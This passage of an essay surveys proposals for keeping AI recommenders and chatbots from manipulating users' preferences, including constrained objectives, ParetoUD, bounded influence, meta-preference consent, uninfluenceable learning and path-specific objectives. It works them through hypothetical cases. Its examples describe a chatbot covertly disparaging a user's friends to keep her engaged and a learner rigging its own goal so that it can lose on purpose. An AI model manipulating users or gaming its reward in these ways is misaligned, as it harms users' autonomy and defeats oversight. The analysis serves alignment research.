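Under this objective, the system leaves the original Bob alone, because without the system he would never have come to like conspiracy content. The objective also avoids most of the lock-in that comes from using his initial attitudes. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him, and would return to his original state of mind after one step without the system. Over three steps, the best plan is to show him the content once and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

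The objective still fails Derek, the would-be poet. Without his assistant he would go on longing to be a poet and never become one, so the attitudes he would have had anyway favour pushing him into a life he will hate. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter objective, which scores each step by the person's actual attitudes but forbids any departure from her natural course:

maximise E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

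The symbol ξ^θ stands for the whole sequence of her states of mind, and π for the system's policy. In most of their examples, this constraint makes inaction the only optimal policy. Under both objectives, the system also gives up on helping people improve on the attitudes they would have had anyway, which is what tutors and therapists are for.

To apply either objective to Ada, the developer has to know how she would have felt about her friends without the chatbot's influence. Both objectives then count against history (b), because without that influence she would have gone on enjoying her friends' company. Neither counts against (a) or (c), since the arguments with her friends and the long journey home would have happened anyway. The constraint resembles Mele's negative conditions, but it covers only this one system's influence, and it forbids good influence along with bad. For example,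 it would forbid the chatbot from joining the discussion in (a) and truthfully pointing out that Ada came home exhausted from most of these evenings, if that remark would have changed her mind.

Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot. If the baseline is a chatbot that never replies, Ada could not have come to prefer its company in any of the histories, so even her considered preference in (a) would count as the chatbot's influence. A chatbot that answers questions but never comments on her friends is a more sensible baseline, but someone has to choose it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticises an earlier paper by Micah Carroll and others for treating the changes that random recommendations would cause as natural. A random selection of videos can change people too. Carroll and colleagues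 accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence in cases where inaction is hardest to define.

### Influence that every state of mind accepts

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits some influence, which they call ParetoUD. Write EU_θ(π) for the average total score that a person in state of mind θ would give to policy π. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

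EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where Θ contains every state of mind she could reach. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by some state of mind and at least as good by all the rest.

The rule gives every reachable state of mind a veto, so if one of them ranks inaction strictly above every alternative, the rule permits only inaction. By the original Bob's standards, doing nothing for three steps scores 30, while showing him the content once and then stopping scores −80, so he vetoes even one showing. The converted Bob would much prefer the content, but his preference cannot cancel the veto. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the rule also forbids her trainer from ever nudging her off the couch.

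Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction, because inaction always qualifies. This is slightly too harsh, because inaction always passes the first test but fails the second whenever another policy is better judged from one state of mind and no worse judged from the others. Warning Ada that her train is cancelled would probably pass, since she would welcome the warning whatever she thought of her friends.

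Agreement becomes harder to reach as a system becomes more persuasive, because each additional state of mind it *could* produce adds another possible veto. If the chatbot could make Ada despise her friends, that hypothetical Ada can block a reminder about a friend's birthday, even if the chatbot never makes her despise anyone.

Like Christman's test, the rule relies on the person's own reactions instead of a list of forbidden methods. It handles Beth's case better than his test does, because it still counts her judgment from before the brainwashing. But Christman asks about a value in light of its history, whereas this rule uses only people's scores for what the system does. The earlier Ada would veto the disparaging remarks in (b), but she might also veto the honest remark about her exhaustion if keeping her friends mattered most to her. The rule does not exclude (a) or (c), where the chatbot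 did nothing to change her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Limits on the size of the change

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will influence people and try to limit how much. Their bounded-influence condition compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] )

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

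The function d measures the distance between two states of mind, so Δ(t) is how far the person's expected attitudes at step t are from what they would have been under the baseline. B limits the total, and δ_max limits each step. The system may pursue any estimate of her well-being within these limits.

Suppose Ada rates evenings with her friends from 0 to 10, and under the baseline her rating would stay at 8. The chatbot lowers it by half a point a week. With δ_max set at 2, the chatbot reaches the cap in the fourth week and must not go further. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on speed, but their formula limits the total distance from the baseline at any time. This is an advantage in cases like that of Sally's patient psychologists, who would gain nothing by working slowly.

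Unfortunately, a lasting change uses up far more of the budget than a passing one, even if it is a love of music that Ada is glad to have. If her rating stayed two points below the baseline after the fourth week, she would use another two points of budget every week, and a budget of 20 would run out in the twelfth week without any further change in her. Using expected attitudes also leaves a gap, because a chatbot that was equally likely to raise or lower Ada's rating by two points would have an expected effect of zero.

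In philosophy, the closest match to this limit is Mele's clause about sudden and radical change, although Mele combines it with three others. A limit based only on the size of a change cannot distinguish argument from disparagement. The chatbot in (b) could keep disparaging Ada's friends until it reached the limit, and an honest chatbot in (a) would have to stop at the same point. Nothing in history (c) counts toward the limit.

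Much depends on the choice of baseline, π₀. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A developer who chose a rival company's chatbot that also disparaged people's friends might find no divergence in (b). Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. In the case of the woman who goes hungry for her husband and sons, for example, the limits would protect the preference that her society taught her.

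Another of their conditions, epistemic integrity, comes closer to describing what went wrong in (b). It requires that a system not be expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. Whether a friend is draining is partly a matter of taste, which the condition does not cover. But Ada also falsely believed that the chatbot's remarks responded to what she told it about each friend.

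### Asking people how they want to change

Baselines and budgets ignore what the person thinks of being changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that designers need to know what the person thinks. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are attitudes toward one's own preferences, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. For example, a man might want to love opera (a meta-preference) and want to come to love it by listening to it rather than through hypnosis (a preference-change preference).

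Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis cannot replace such information, because some people are glad that a recommender changed their tastes. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he misses out on a lot of good food. A system that protected this dislike as part of his natural course would not help him. They also distinguish disapproving of a taste from wanting to lose it, since someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to give it up.

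They propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. But film classifications describe what is in the film, and predicting its effect on a particular viewer is much harder. They add that a system could show the user the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred that she loves 1970s musicals, she can say whether that is true of her more generally, and if it isn't, the system can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

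This moves Christman's question about the process from after the change to before it. It also allows Mele's exception for a person who arranges to have her own capacities bypassed. In (b), Ada would have to agree in advance to a chatbot that called her friends draining, whatever she said about them, until she saw less of them. She would refuse unless she was the soft-hearted Ada who wanted help dropping people who treated her badly. In (a), the chatbot would have nothing to ask. In (c), the chatbot did not cause the change, but if it noticed that Ada was going out less, it could ask whether she minded. The baselines give it no reason to do so.

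However, a system can also change what people consent to. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could target a user's meta-preferences and so make later changes to her preferences look legitimate. They do not know how easy this would be, but they say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. In their example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. But the restaurant is not trying to make her stop caring about her health, so the example is weak evidence that her wish would withstand a system rewarded for weakening it.

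Recording these attitudes early, before the system has had time to influence them, would help. If Ada said in her first week that she did not want the chatbot to work on her opinions of people without telling her, it could not obtain her consent later through what it told her about insecure people. Recording attitudes early risks locking them in. That risk is smaller for preferences about methods than for preferences about results, because Ada can rule out secret persuasion at twenty without deciding who her friends will be at forty.

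This protection depends on the attitudes on record, which may themselves be products of manipulation. The woman whose guardians raised her to revere the founder of a sect might ask, before using any chatbot, never to hear criticism of him. A system that honored this request would reinforce the reverence her guardians instilled. Franklin and colleagues warn against giving such attitudes automatic priority, because a weak meta-preference should not override a strong first-order preference. It seems best to let people revise the record, but away from the system, after some delay, and with the original wording in front of them. This would keep the chatbot from overseeing changes to the record that constrains it, though it would not undo the effects of the woman's upbringing.

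### Removing the reward for influence

An older line of work tries to design learners that have no reason to influence people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent recommends. The child may ask either parent, and banking brings in 10 units of reward while medicine brings in 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and is effectively choosing a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

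If the parents always agree, the child's choice of parent makes no difference, and the answer reveals something that was already settled. The process is then uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that links possible environments μ to reward functions R, such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The left side is the probability that the learning process ρ assigns to R after the complete record of actions and observations, hₙ. On the right side, that record matters only as evidence about which environment the learner is in, given its initial beliefs ξ, so nothing the learner does can change what it ought to aim for.

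A weaker requirement is that the learner's actions should not change the reward function it can expect to end up with. Armstrong and colleagues call this being unriggable, and use a chess example to show that it is not enough. A coin toss decides which side a program will play, and the program's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals so that it will aim for its own side to lose. The goal is still equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. The program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The bounded-influence formula has a similar weakness because it also compares only expected values.

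Uninfluenceable learning is more like a condition on evidence than like Christman's or Mele's conditions. Ada's approval in (b), like Beth's first enthusiasm for philosophy, is poor evidence of what suits her, and an uninfluenceable learner could not raise its score by producing that approval. The learner could treat Ada's approval in (a) and (c) as information about her. It would have trouble with a new value that she formed by talking honestly with the chatbot itself, because under the definition, what she wants is a fact that exists before the conversation.

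Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extended this approach to systems that need to respond to people without using them. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's political beliefs are an example. The designers separate the delicate part, Z, from the rest and train the system only on effects of its actions that do not reach the reward through Z. To do this, they calculate the reward as if Z had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

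Their example is a robot trained to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. Taking the long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream will have melted, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. If the person's position is delicate, the robot's training counts the short path as blocked even after a push, so pushing earns nothing and the robot goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path. Likewise, a chatbot trained this way could adapt to a change in Ada's friendships without any incentive to cause one.

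Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Some drift remained because an accurate recommender keeps showing these simulated users what they already like, which strengthens their interest in it. Even recommending articles at random caused some drift.

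Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its side effects are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and say is hard to prove. In terms of the dispute about manipulation, the method addresses the worry about manipulators, such as the psychologists who wanted Sally to change. It does not address the worry about bypassing, which arises even when no one intends the change, as with the storm that changed Natalie.

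In history (b), if the remarks kept Ada talking *because* they turned her against her friends, then treating her view of her friends as delicate would remove the reward for making them. If they kept her talking because gossip is fun, the reward would not depend on her view of her friends, and the chatbot would go on making the remarks and turn her against her friends as a side effect. The developer would also struggle to find out which was true, because experiments cannot in general isolate these effects over more than one step, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people work.

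Farquhar and colleagues present several earlier proposals as special cases of their own, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues and a method that freezes a model of the user's preferences and uses it to reward the system. Later researchers have been less hopeful about removing incentives. Carroll and colleagues class the path-specific method with natural shifts reward, which pushes Derek into poetry. Freezing a model of the user's preferences risks lock-in. Ordinary training does not seem to solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues examined preference models, which score an assistant's possible replies during training. They selected the highest-scoring of several replies to a prompt, and strengthened the selection by adding more candidates. The model sometimes favoured replies that could disempower the user over available replies that could not, though it had no strong preference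 for them. Sharma and colleagues recommend making the user's empowerment an explicit part of what such models reward.

### Judging the process

A reward for empowerment requires an account of which changes leave a person in charge. Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, judges legitimacy by the process of change, not by whether the new value is good. On her provisional account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they are to slow, stop or reverse it. This is close to Christman's 1991 question of whether the person would have resisted the change, but Ammann adds that resistance must have been possible.

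Ada did well by this standard in (a), where she tried seeing the group less often before making up her mind. In (b) she could not correct a process she had not noticed. History (c) falls between them, because nobody obstructed her but she did little to direct the process. Of these proposals, only Ammann's distinguishes (c) from both (a) and (b). It is also the hardest to turn into a formula, since a learner would have to estimate what Ada could notice and change, as well as what she did.

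Choices contain very little information about how a preference was formed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preference ranking looks the same whether someone puts her career before her relationships out of her own ambition or because of pressure from others. The paper argues that corrections such as meta-preferences rely on standards from outside the preferences, for instance by requiring "full information" without defining it. It proposes that systems record values together with the reasons for them. A new value could then count as an improvement if it repairs an error or omission in the old one.

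Ada could meet that standard in (a) by explaining that she had always considered her friends' feelings and never her own tiredness, but she could give the same explanation just as sincerely in (b). Participants in Hall and colleagues' study argued well for opinions they had never held, so stated reasons would need to be checked against the logs. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation among their open questions.

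Even without any manipulation, a learner has to separate changes of mind from noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which spanned up to two weeks.

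When participants faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They compared the 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable with the 153 for whom neither was. AI models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group.

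A single changed answer from Ada would therefore show very little, and a baseline built from her first answers would include some of the random variation in them. The developer would need to ask her the same questions several times before the chatbot could have influenced her, or compare many users of different versions of it. The participants were also judging strangers in imaginary cases over several days, so the figures may not apply to views about one's own friends that change over months.

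Some participants relied increasingly on the one or two facts they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a learner should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should prefer the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices, and more choices would not settle the question. They conclude that learners also need to collect people's reasons.
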